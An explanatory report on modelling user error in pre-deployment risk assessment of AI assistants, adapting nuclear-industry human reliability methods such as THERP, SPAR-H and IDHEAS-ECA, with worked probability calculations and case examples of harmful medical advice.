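# Modelling realistic user error in pre-deployment risk assessment of AI assistants

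## What counts as user error, and why do tests of the model alone miss it?

An AI assistant is a system that people ask for information, advice or work. An assistant that takes actions itself, such as sending email or running code, is an agent. Developers test these systems before release to estimate what harm they could do, but most tests examine only what the model writes in reply to a prompt. Harm also depends on what users do. They leave out facts the assistant needs, misread its answers, accept its mistakes and approve actions without reading them. Two older branches of engineering deal with such errors. Human reliability analysis (HRA), best known from nuclear power, is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at defined tasks. Usability engineers, who work on medical devices among other products, watch people use a product and redesign it where they make mistakes.

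### An exchange that goes wrong

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked volunteers to act out written medical cases and consult a large language model (LLM) about what to do. Two volunteers sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A lack of medical knowledge in the model does not explain the bad answer, because the study's three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full text of the cases directly.

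An exchange like this one has several points at which a user can fail, and most of them offer a way back.

1. The user decides what to type. Someone without medical training may not know that the sudden onset of a headache matters more than how long it has lasted. A question from the assistant can bring the missing fact out, or the user may add it later.
2. The user reads the reply. If it lists several possible causes, the user has to choose among them and may settle on the mildest. Asking which cause would be the most dangerous reopens the matter.
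3. The user decides whether to believe it. Lying down in a dark room is sensible advice for a migraine, so it does not look wrong. A call to a medical helpline could expose the error.
4. The user acts, or stays in bed. Worsening symptoms or a worried relative may still lead to an ambulance.

Some volunteers in the study did steer the conversation away from a model's mistakes. But the volunteer who was told to go to bed had done nothing recognisably different from the one who got the right advice. Whether the wrong advice counts as user error depends on the definition.

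### Error, misuse and over-reliance

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US regulator's guidance for manufacturers, gives a workable definition of use error. A use error is something a user does or fails to do that the manufacturer did not expect and that produces a result the user did not expect. The result must be one that did or could cause harm, and a failure of the device must not be its only cause. That last condition makes the headache case borderline. If the model would have given bad advice in reply to any reasonable message, this was a product failure rather than a use error. If a fuller message would have brought the right advice, the omission was a use error even though the user could not have known what to add, because the definition does not require carelessness. Deciding whether to call an ambulance is a critical task,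 the guidance's term for a task that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. Such tasks deserve the most attention.

Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The FDA counts inappropriate use as a source of hazard when the manufacturer anticipated it and could have made it safer but did not. Terms of service can show what a company anticipated. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, which tell professionals to verify the output and not to rely on it "primarily or solely". A company that writes such a clause has presumably foreseen that some professionals will skip the check.

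Deliberate misuse is the use of an assistant by someone who intends harm. The nearest category in the FDA's guidance, abnormal use, is broader because it covers reckless use as well as sabotage, provided that no reasonable interface design could have prevented either.

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, or when the user should have checked it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. On their account, a programmer who accepts suggested code containing a security hole has over-relied, whether or not she trusts the tool. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking, so that people miss problems or take wrong actions. People also rely on a system to save time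 or reduce their workload, and a programmer with a deadline may accept code she has doubts about.

"Misuse" has different meanings in human factors research and AI safety. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper shaped the vocabulary of human factors research, defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as the neglect of automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes misuse as inadvertent and gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In AI safety, the word usually means malicious use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, uses "misuse by bad actors" to describe acts such as seeking help with biological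 weapons. A good result on a developer's misuse evaluation therefore provides no evidence about over-reliance.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual way of sorting use errors by where they arise comes from the psychologist James Reason. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that later work on human reliability has widely adopted his classification.

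A slip is a sound plan badly carried out: a user means to ask about a 5 mg dose and types 50. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a user intends to mention that she takes a blood thinner and forgets. (Xiao and colleagues group lapses with errors of planning, but most accounts of Reason's scheme place them beside slips, in the carrying out.)

A mistake is a plan that was wrong from the start. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who set out to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and, exactly as he intended, used it in place of table salt for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon had hallucinations.

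Users commit a violation when they knowingly break a rule, usually without meaning to harm anyone. For example, a company may require staff to read every command an agent proposes, but an employee may turn on automatic approval to finish sooner.

The remedy depends on the type of error. A confirmation prompt such as "Did you mean 50 mg?" may catch the slip, but it would not have helped the man with the bromide, who was sure he was right. A standard question about current medicines helps with the lapse. The employee who has switched off the approvals probably needs fewer approvals or more time.

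Reliability engineers also use a coarser division, which Xiao and colleagues credit to Alan Swain. Errors of commission are wrong or unnecessary actions, and errors of omission are necessary actions that a person leaves out. An assistant's chat log contains a mistyped dose but not a symptom the user never mentioned, so a developer who studies only logs will undercount omissions.

### Does the term "human error" blame the user?

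Many safety researchers dislike the term because, in Xiao and colleagues' summary, it is biased and tends to hide why systems fail. The US road safety agency attributes 94% of crashes to driver error, and others have turned that into a claim that human error causes 94% of serious accidents, which leaves little room for roads or cars as causes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made mistakes while the control panel was giving them unclear signals. An investigator who blames only the operators will have them retrained and leave the panel unchanged. Developers of AI assistants face the same temptation to blame the user, since they can always say that the user should have mentioned the symptom or checked the advice.

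An error rate is a property of a task, an interface and a context together, not of people, and it changes when any of the three changes. FDA guidance likewise treats users, the places where they use a device, and the interface as parts of one system. On this view, a device that demands more perception or reasoning than its users are capable of is itself a hazard. The bromide case can be read the same way. The man's doctors did not have his chat log, so nobody knows what ChatGPT told him. When the doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. With an assistant that asked about the purpose, the same man might well have kept using table salt.

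This reply holds only if anyone who publishes an error rate also publishes the conditions under which it was measured. The critics have in mind statements like "Half of users leave out a key symptom" that don't include what the assistant asked those users.

### The user each test assumes

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides current safety testing into static benchmarks, ratings by outside annotators, and red-teaming. Developers also test their safeguards and, for the most serious risks, run trials with human participants. Each of these methods rests on an assumption about who is using the model.

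| Kind of test | What happens | User assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model answers a fixed set of questions | None |
| Annotation | People rate the model's outputs | A judge, often an expert, who does not act on the answer |
| Red-teaming | People or attacking models try to draw out harmful output | An attacker |
| Safeguard test | The model receives harmful and harmless requests | Someone with a clear request, or an attacker |
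| Uplift trial | People attempt a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in, with the model's help | An expert or a novice with a harmful aim |

A benchmark can include a user's words without testing how users behave. HealthBench consists of 5,000 patient conversations and more than 48,000 grading criteria written by experts, but the patient's lines are written in advance. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 66.7%, before adjustment for answer length, therefore does not measure whether a patient would forget to mention a symptom or what they would do after reading the answer.

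Annotation involves people, but Vaccaro and colleagues observe that they serve as measuring instruments. Google, for instance, asked specialists to judge a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Red-teaming gives the user a more active role, but it ends once the model produces harmful content, so the testers do not find out what a person would have done with it.

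In its safeguard tests, Anthropic sends single harmful and benign requests in seven languages. It also runs longer conversations with a simulated user, a language model playing a person who tries to steer the tested model towards harm. OpenAI draws some of its test conversations from real use, which brings them closer to ordinary people, but it deliberately picks difficult ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so they cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong.

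Uplift trials measure how much more a person can achieve with an assistant than with other available resources. They come closest to testing a person and a model together, although their participants want the harmful result. Anthropic remarked, from its red-teaming on biological and chemical weapons, that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while those who didn't carried the errors forward. If that also holds for ordinary advice, a test with expert users will make an assistant look safer than it is for everyone else.

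*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) shows how much leaving out the user can distort a safety score. The researchers collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and personal finance. Another model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose profile it was given. For highly vulnerable people, the rating of the same answers fell from 5, "safe", to 3, "somewhat unsafe". The gap did not close when the questions included the personal facts that people said they would be most likely to disclose. The size of the drop depends on the judging model, whose ratings the researchers did not formally validate against human ones, but the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects. The experiment covers only missing context, and doesn't test whether users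 misread answers or act on bad ones.

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026), a survey of tests in which a model works through many steps, finds that existing work on the more complex interactions concentrates on whether the task succeeds and how efficiently. It lists recoverability among the comparatively underdeveloped qualities, even though such tests leave room for things to go wrong and then be put right.

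### Terms for putting numbers on error

The FDA considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine and advises manufacturers to assess such errors by the severity of the possible harm. Practitioners of human reliability analysis (HRA) do estimate this probability and have a vocabulary for doing so.

The human error probability (HEP) is the chance that a person fails at a defined task in a defined context, ideally measured as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. In the headache case, one HEP would be the share of users who leave the decisive symptom out of their first message. A performance shaping factor (PSF), which some methods call a performance influencing factor, is a condition that raises or lowers an HEP, such as time pressure, a poor interface or, in this case, severe pain.

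An event tree is a diagram that branches at each step that could succeed or fail. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The headache tree would branch on whether the message was complete, whether the advice was right, and whether the user checked it. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. A user who does not know that sudden onset matters will tend to leave it out of the message and to find the wrong advice plausible. An analyst who treats those two failures as unrelated will underestimate the risk.

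Engineers use "recovery" to mean noticing and correcting an error before it causes harm. Xiao and colleagues list three stages at which it may happen: detection, indication and correction. The man who ate sodium bromide got well after three weeks in hospital, but this was not recovery in the engineers' sense, because he had already been harmed.

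## How do engineers calculate the probability of a human error?

Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of human error as part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment failures and human failures to estimate how often a plant would suffer serious damage. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides the analysis of human error into three phases: identifying the errors that could matter, modelling how they combine, and estimating their probabilities. More than 50 methods exist, and they differ most in how they estimate the probabilities.

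### From a pair of valves to a plant's risk

In one of the course's examples, operators have to isolate the reactor's cooling circuit from a second system that removes leftover heat after a shutdown. The analyst first defines the failure as not isolating the circuit. A usable definition also includes the equipment affected and the time available, since closing a valve after the damage has happened would not count as success.

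The analyst then does a task analysis, which means reading the procedures, interviewing operators and breaking the job into steps: restore signal power, restore power to the control circuits, and close at least one of two valves. The analyst could split "close the valve" further into finding the switch, turning it and checking that a light has gone out. The level of detail depends on the method and on how much the event matters.

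Each step then receives a human error probability (HEP). In the example, each power step has an HEP of 0.01, as does the first valve, while the second valve has an HEP of 0.5. The operators fail if they miss either power step or if they fail to close both valves. The chance of missing both valves is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and adding the three ways to fail gives 0.025. The sum is slightly too high because it counts some combinations twice. An event tree avoids this by following each path separately:

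0.01 + (0.99 × 0.01) + (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0248

The human error probability (HEP) for the second valve is fifty times that for the first, although the two jobs look alike. An analyst would get almost exactly the second valve's HEP by assuming that operators who have just failed to close one valve are likely to fail with the other.

The analyst also adjusts the HEPs for performance shaping factors (PSFs), such as stress or a confusing control panel, and looks for chances for operators to correct their errors. On an event tree, a dashed line from a failure branch back to the success path represents such a recovery. If an alarm led operators to correct nine in ten of their failures in time, the probability of 0.025 would fall to 0.0025.

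Finally, engineers enter the number into the PRA alongside the failure rates of pumps and power supplies. Suppose operators need to isolate the circuit once in 100 years, and nothing else can prevent damage if they fail. Without the alarm, the plant would then suffer damage from this cause about once in 4,000 years.

Most human errors in a PRA are not analysed in this much detail. Analysts often start by assigning an error a deliberately high probability, such as 0.5. If the plant's total risk barely changes, they don't need to analyse the error further. For the errors that do matter, Kelly and Boring roughly estimate ordinary performance at between one error in 100 attempts and one in 1,000, and exceptionally good performance at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. These rates are much higher than the failure rates of typical hardware, and the course warns against the temptation to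 assign lower ones.

### THERP: looking up each step

Most later methods derive from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed for the NRC. The final handbook, published in 1983, contains 27 tables of error probabilities and related adjustments for small, specific tasks. The draft by Swain and Guttmann (1980), *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, already had tables for misreading a display, forgetting an item in a spoken instruction, and failing to notice a mistake in someone else's work.

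An analyst using THERP draws an event tree of the subtasks and works through it in this order:

1. Find the table that best fits each subtask and take its nominal HEP. The table also supplies an error factor, which expresses the uncertainty. A median of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 means a range from 0.0002 to 0.005.
2. Multiply the nominal HEP by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience. The result is the basic HEP.
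3. Raise the basic HEP if an earlier failure makes this one more likely. The result is the conditional HEP.
4. Multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in failure, and add up the paths.
5. Change the doubtful values and assumptions within reason, and see how much the total moves.

Kelly and Boring note that analysts often misapply THERP by looking up one number for a whole job without modelling its subtasks. THERP's tables cover actions such as turning a particular kind of switch, so the method is of little use for tasks whose steps nobody can predict, including much of what people do with an AI assistant.

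Swain and Guttmann claimed only modest precision. They thought their probabilities were adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". The last two of their ten analysis steps are to suggest changes to the system and to evaluate those changes by repeating the other steps. When HEPs are used this way, they can all be wrong by the same factor and still show which of two control panels is better.

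### HEART: a generic task and its conditions

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from 1986, needs much less detail. The analyst picks the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal error probability. The tasks range from simple routine jobs to unfamiliar ones done at speed.

The analyst then chooses the error-producing conditions (HEART's term for adverse PSFs) that apply. Each condition has a maximum effect, the factor by which it would multiply the error rate at its worst, and the analyst judges what proportion of that effect is present. The analyst subtracts one from the maximum, multiplies by the proportion, and adds one to get the weighted factor. For example, a condition that could at worst triple the error rate, and that the analyst judges to be half present, contributes a factor of 2. The final HEP is the generic task's value multiplied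 by all the weighted factors.

HEART is quick because an analyst can use one generic task to represent a whole job. But two analysts may choose different generic tasks, or disagree about how far a condition is present. HEART multiplies the values for the task and the conditions, so either disagreement directly changes the calculated error probability.

### SPAR-H: eight factors on a worksheet

The NRC's simplified method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), starts with two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all thinking, from interpreting puzzling readings to simply deciding to act, while action covers steps such as pressing a button or turning a dial. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out, because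 people rarely act without some thought.

The analyst then rates eight PSFs on a worksheet and multiplies the nominal value by the number printed beside each rating. These are the extreme ratings for diagnosis:

| Factor | Worst rating with a multiplier | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: 10 | Expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5 | Nominal: 1 |
| Complexity | Highly complex: 5 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
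| Experience and training | Low: 10 | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50 | Diagnostic or symptom-oriented: 0.5 |
| Ergonomics and interface | Missing or misleading: 50 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded: 5 | Nominal: 1 |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 | Good: 0.8 |

Two ratings have no multiplier. If the time is inadequate or the person is unfit to do the task, the probability of failure is 1.

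Take an operator who has to work out what is wrong under high stress (a multiplier of 2), in a moderately complex situation (2), with a poor interface (10). These are the values on the NRC worksheet, and their product is 40. Multiplying the nominal 0.01 by 40 gives 0.4. With larger multipliers the same arithmetic can produce a probability above 1, which is impossible, so SPAR-H includes a correction. If N is the nominal HEP and S is the product of the multipliers, then

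HEP = (N × S) / (N × (S − 1) + 1)

Here that is 0.4 / 1.39, or about 0.29. The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 40 to 99, which is a probability of 40/139. The result stays below 1 however large S becomes.

The NRC's documents give different rules for when to apply the correction. The worksheet applies it when there are three or more negative PSFs, which makes the operator's HEP 0.29. Whaley and colleagues apply it when the uncorrected HEP would exceed 1, so their rule, read literally, leaves the operator's HEP at 0.4. But their rule covers cases that the worksheet's rule misses. For example, misleading instruments (50) and a highly complex situation (5) are only two negative PSFs, but they produce an uncorrected HEP of 2.5.

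An analyst's judgment can matter just as much. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem under several headings, and stress often results from other factors on the list. If the analyst decides that this operator is under stress only because the interface is poor, they drop the stress multiplier, which leaves two negative factors and an HEP of 0.2. Adding the action part raises the estimate instead, because the same three ratings give a corrected action HEP of about 0.04, bringing the original total to roughly 0.32.

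SPAR-H also has a suggested floor of 0.00001 for any single HEP. Whaley and colleagues explain the floor by noting that heart attacks kill men in their forties at a rate of about one per million hours. An analyst who claims that an operator will err only once in a million attempts would therefore have to include the chance of a fatal heart attack, along with many other unlikely events that nobody has modelled.

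The SPAR-H multipliers look more exact than their documentation warrants. Boring and Blackman (2007) wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* to explain where the multipliers came from, because the method's own documents had not done so clearly.

### IDHEAS-ECA: five mental functions and a clock

The NRC wanted a method that also covered situations the older ones did not, such as the use of portable emergency equipment. In 2022, its staff published the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The method is meant for any engineered system in which people have a role, so it is a more natural candidate for use outside nuclear power than a table of valve errors.

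The analyst first finds the critical tasks, those whose failure would make the whole action fail. For each task, the analyst asks which of five functions it requires: detecting information, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and coordinating between teams. Each function can fail separately, so an operator may see an alarm but misunderstand it, or understand it but choose the wrong response.

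Context enters through 20 performance influencing factors, the method's name for PSFs. Three of them set the base probability for each type of failure: how familiar the scenario is, whether the information is available and reliable, and how complex the task is. The other 17 raise the base through weights. A weight is the error rate that researchers observed with some adverse condition present, divided by the rate without it. The formula for one type of failure is

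P = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / Re

where the w's are the weights and Re is a recovery factor. The weights add up rather than multiply. If the three SPAR-H multipliers of 2, 2 and 10 were weights in this formula, they would raise the base by a factor of 12 instead of 40. Whether bad conditions add or multiply is an empirical question, and the answer matters most when several occur together.

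The analyst combines all the types of failure, across all critical tasks, into a single probability, Pc, which is one minus the probability that every part goes right.

Running out of time gets its own term, Pt, the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Kelly and Boring have an example in which a sequence of operator actions takes 197.5 minutes and the reactor core would suffer damage after 360. On averages alone, there is plenty of time. But a few crews often take much longer than the rest, so the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, which has a long tail of slow crews. The analyst also describes the time available as a distribution and calculates how often a draw from the first exceeds a draw from the second. The overall result is

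HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

For example, a Pc of 0.02 and a Pt of 0.05 give an HEP of 0.069. Mistakes people make because they feel rushed count toward Pc, where time pressure is one of the 20 factors. Pt covers people who work correctly at a normal pace but still finish too late.

The recovery factor is the least settled part of the formula. Its default is 1, meaning no recovery, and a value of 10 would cut the probability to a tenth. NRC provides no reference values, because the chance of recovery depends so much on the situation. Instead, the analyst may claim recovery only under four conditions:

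- The person can still go back and do the failed task correctly.
- Something signals that it went wrong.
- Somebody is responsible for watching for that signal.
- The signal comes early enough to leave time for the correction.

Even then, extra credit may count the same safeguard twice, because the base values already reflect people checking their own work or having a colleague check it. The lowest values assume a supervised crew with peer checking. Someone consulting a chatbot alone at home has neither, so those values would be too low.

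### When one failure leads to another

Suppose two people check the same calculation, and each misses an error one time in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss it one time in 10,000. But the second person may trust the first, or both may misread the same badly printed figure. This kind of dependence can raise the probability that both miss the error by more than any stress multiplier would.

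THERP defines five levels of dependence between tasks. The analyst picks a level by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, space and time, then uses that level's equation to calculate the probability that the second task fails once the first has failed. In the equations, k is the human error probability (HEP) the second task would have if it were independent of the first.

| Level | Probability that the second fails, given that the first has | With k = 0.01 | Both fail |
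|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The joint failure is about 15 times as likely under moderate dependence as under independence, and about 50 times as likely under high dependence. Under complete dependence, the second check adds no protection.

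When k is small, the conditional probability depends much more on the chosen dependence level than on k itself. Under moderate dependence, a k of 0.001 gives a conditional probability of 0.144. If stress raises k fivefold, to 0.005, the conditional probability rises only to 0.147. Refining the HEP of a second check therefore adds little accuracy if the analyst chooses the wrong dependence level.

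SPAR-H uses the same equations, and the analyst chooses the level of dependence by checking whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether any new information arrives in between. The same crew acting in the same place within a short time gets complete dependence, while a different crew acting much later gets low dependence. A third error in a chain of checks must get at least moderate dependence, and a fourth must get at least high dependence.

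Whaley and colleagues advise against applying these rules mechanically. THERP assigns dependence between small subtasks, where it is normal. SPAR-H deals with whole events, and they regard dependence between those as the exception. They think it arises when an operator forms a wrong picture of the situation, because every decision based on that picture is then likely to be wrong too. New information can prevent further errors if it makes the operator reconsider. They expect dependence when a checker stands beside the operator, knows and trusts the operator, and has no form to fill in.

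A misunderstanding can persist in the headache case too. A user who rereads the answer an hour later still does not know that sudden onset matters, so rereading is unlikely to help.

Much depends on the five levels, but Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that they never had a documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising the levels as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

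Yang and Park begin by showing that the five equations are really one. Each is a weighted average of independence and certain failure:

P(second fails, given that the first has) = a + (1 − a)k

The weight a is the degree of dependence. It is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, about 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. It can also take any value in between, and an experimenter can estimate it by counting failures:

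a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

Here w is the number of trials in which the first action failed, and m is the number in which both failed. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

They applied the formula to students who had brought a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, since professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. The paper lists eight pairs of actions as examples, with 12 to 16 trials each, and the estimates of a range from 20% to 100%. This spread is weak evidence against fixed levels because the estimates rest on very few errors. In one pair, two students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, which gives an a of 50%. The estimate would have been zero if neither had failed the second action, and 100% if both had.

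The value of k is also doubtful. Yang and Park could not observe how often the students would have failed without the influence of earlier errors, so they used SPAR-H's nominal action value of 0.001. Yet the students failed the first action in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. If their independent failure rate on the second action was 25%, the estimate falls from 50% to 33%. All eight listed pairs also include at least one double failure, so they can't be used to estimate how common independence is.

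A regression on six features of the action pairs produced some plausible results, such as lower dependence when the two actions took place in different areas of the display. Oddly, dependence was higher when the actions required different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest this may be because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it are two halves of one task. They call the analysis preliminary and are adding data. So far they offer a way to measure dependence, but the old levels still have no tested replacement.

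### Extending the methods to automation and AI

HRA has already spread from control rooms to aviation. CARA, for example, is a method for air traffic control derived from HEART. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) applies a newer method, Phoenix, to people struggling with automation on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed shortly after take-off in March 2019.

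A sensor on the left side of the aircraft had failed and was reporting a dangerously steep angle to the oncoming air. An automatic system called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots stopped MCAS by cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser, the tail surface it was moving. But they had left the automatic throttle on, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressure was too great for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into its final dive. Their training on the 737 MAX had not covered MCAS.

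A Phoenix analysis begins with a crew response tree, a flowchart of what the crew must do and where they could go wrong. Jafarli and Al-Douri built theirs from the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, with five tasks: hold the control column, disengage the autopilot, disengage the automatic throttle, cut the power, and trim by hand. For each task, they identified the crew failure modes that could make it fail. Phoenix originally had 19 of these modes, covering how crews gather information, make decisions and act, and a later researcher added "no action taken". Jafarli and Al-Douri found 13 occurrences of seven modes, some that happened on the flight and others that only could have. Nine of the 13 involved actions, three involved decisions and one involved gathering information.

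The probabilities came from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that feed into it. Conditions such as noise and poor training feed into mechanisms such as degraded attention, which feed into the failure modes. The base probability of operating the control column incorrectly was 0.00029. High stress and degraded attention raised it to 0.0008.

Trimming by hand had the highest error probability, and two steps that the crew had completed had the lowest. Jafarli and Al-Douri take this as a sign that the results are reasonable. But they knew how the flight had ended when they chose which conditions to include, so the agreement is weak evidence that the method can predict errors. This kind of analysis can also present a design problem as a human one. The tree records the failure to trim as a crew failure, although the wheel was by then too hard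 to turn.

The case is also limited as a model for AI because MCAS followed fixed rules, and the pilots' checklist told them which steps to take against it. An AI assistant can be wrong in a different way each time, and its users have no checklist. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave machine failures to future work, which they think should define failure modes for AI systems, estimate their probabilities and combine them with the probabilities of human error.

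The existing PSFs partly cover this. IDHEAS-ECA has factors for the reliability of information and for how transparent a system is to its operators, and an analyst could rate an assistant on both. SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading instruments fits less well. One example of that rating is an instrument so unreliable that operators ignore it even when it is right, whereas the danger with a usually accurate assistant is that users will believe its errors. A PSF for over-reliance would therefore have to reflect how accurate the assistant has been in the user's experience and how confident its wrong answers sound. The PSF's multiplier would have to come from observing users.

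Boring, who co-taught the NRC course, has counted from one to more than 50 PSFs in different methods, and finds it unclear how much the longer lists have improved the analyses.

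## Where do published human error rates come from, and how accurate are the predictions?

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and the opportunities are harder to count. Accident reports record what went wrong, but seldom how often people did the same task without trouble. The draft NRC staff report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes ideal data as having both counts from the same context, with repeated measurements covering many kinds of people, tasks and conditions. According to the report, no such data exist.

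### The main databases

The THERP handbook is the oldest of the main sources. Swain and Guttmann filled its tables by combining scattered industrial and military data with their own judgement, and most entries do not include the number of observed errors. British researchers built CORE-DATA (Computerised Operator Reliability and Error Database) in the 1990s so that analysts could trace each error rate to its origin.

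Newer projects record people in simulators. The NRC developed SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) with the operator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* explains that the plant's trainers would also use the records, which gives them a reason to keep collecting data. In *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) compare two other projects. HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction) is a Korean database on licensed operators. SHEEP (Simplified Human Error Experimental Program), run by Idaho National Laboratory, records students as well as operators because students are much easier to recruit. IDHEAS-DATA pools results from many sources, and the NRC used it to set the probabilities in IDHEAS-ECA.

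| Database | People observed | What counts as an error | What counts as an opportunity | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP tables | Industrial and military workers, supplemented by judgement | Failure at a small step, such as misreading a display | Mostly not stated | All the tables |
| CORE-DATA | Workers in nuclear, offshore and other industries | Varies by source | Varies by source | Selected entries |
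| SACADA | Licensed US operators in simulators | Unsatisfactory performance on a training objective | Each trial of that objective | Counts up to March 2019 |
| HuREX | Licensed Korean operators in simulator training | An act or omission that could reduce plant safety | Each occurrence of one of 22 types of task | Totals by type of task |
| SHEEP | 36 licensed operators and 36 students, on simplified simulators | As in HuREX | Each occurrence of the 12 or 16 types of task that the simulators allow | Totals by type of task, with examples |
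| IDHEAS-DATA | Professionals, students and others, in studies by many researchers | Varies by source | Varies by source | The tables and their references |

The error rate depends on the size of the unit being counted. SACADA's unit is a training objective, such as the NRC's example of lowering a pressure setting within 45 minutes of a small leak. A crew that took 46 minutes would presumably be counted as unsatisfactory, even if the plant came to no harm. HuREX divides work more finely, so reading one pump's flow rate is a separate opportunity for error. Since one SACADA objective can contain several HuREX tasks, the same crew would tend to have a higher error rate in SACADA.

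In SACADA scenarios labelled as anomalous, operators' diagnoses were unsatisfactory in 8 of 69 trials, but their decisions about how to respond were unsatisfactory in 1 of 92. In HuREX, operators made 19 errors in 9,572 opportunities (0.2%) when checking the state of an indicator, and 29 errors in 556 tasks (about 5%) that required continual adjustment of a control.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3

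The widest range of rates comes from maintenance work at German nuclear plants. Preischl and Hellmich took errors from official event reports and worked out how often workers had done the same tasks. Their results, which Xing and colleagues reproduce, run from about 1 error in 10,000 for simple, frequent tasks to about 1 in 3 for extremely rare ones. Workers selected the wrong control on a panel 7 times in 8,058, made an error connecting a cable to a control cabinet 1 time in 33, and made an error transporting fuel assemblies 1 time in 7.

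Xing and colleagues conclude that familiarity alone can move an error rate from very low to very high. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study started from reported errors. A task that workers had done only three times could enter the data with an error rate of 1 in 3 but not zero, which inflates the figures for rare tasks. There is also a downward bias, since workers may not have reported errors they corrected immediately.

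### What training changes

A database of only licensed operators cannot show how much their training helps. SHEEP gives some idea, because operators and students worked alone through the same scenarios on the same simulators. On the more realistic of the two simulators, students made 86 errors in 9,048 opportunities and operators made 28 in 9,360, so the students' error rate was about three times as high.

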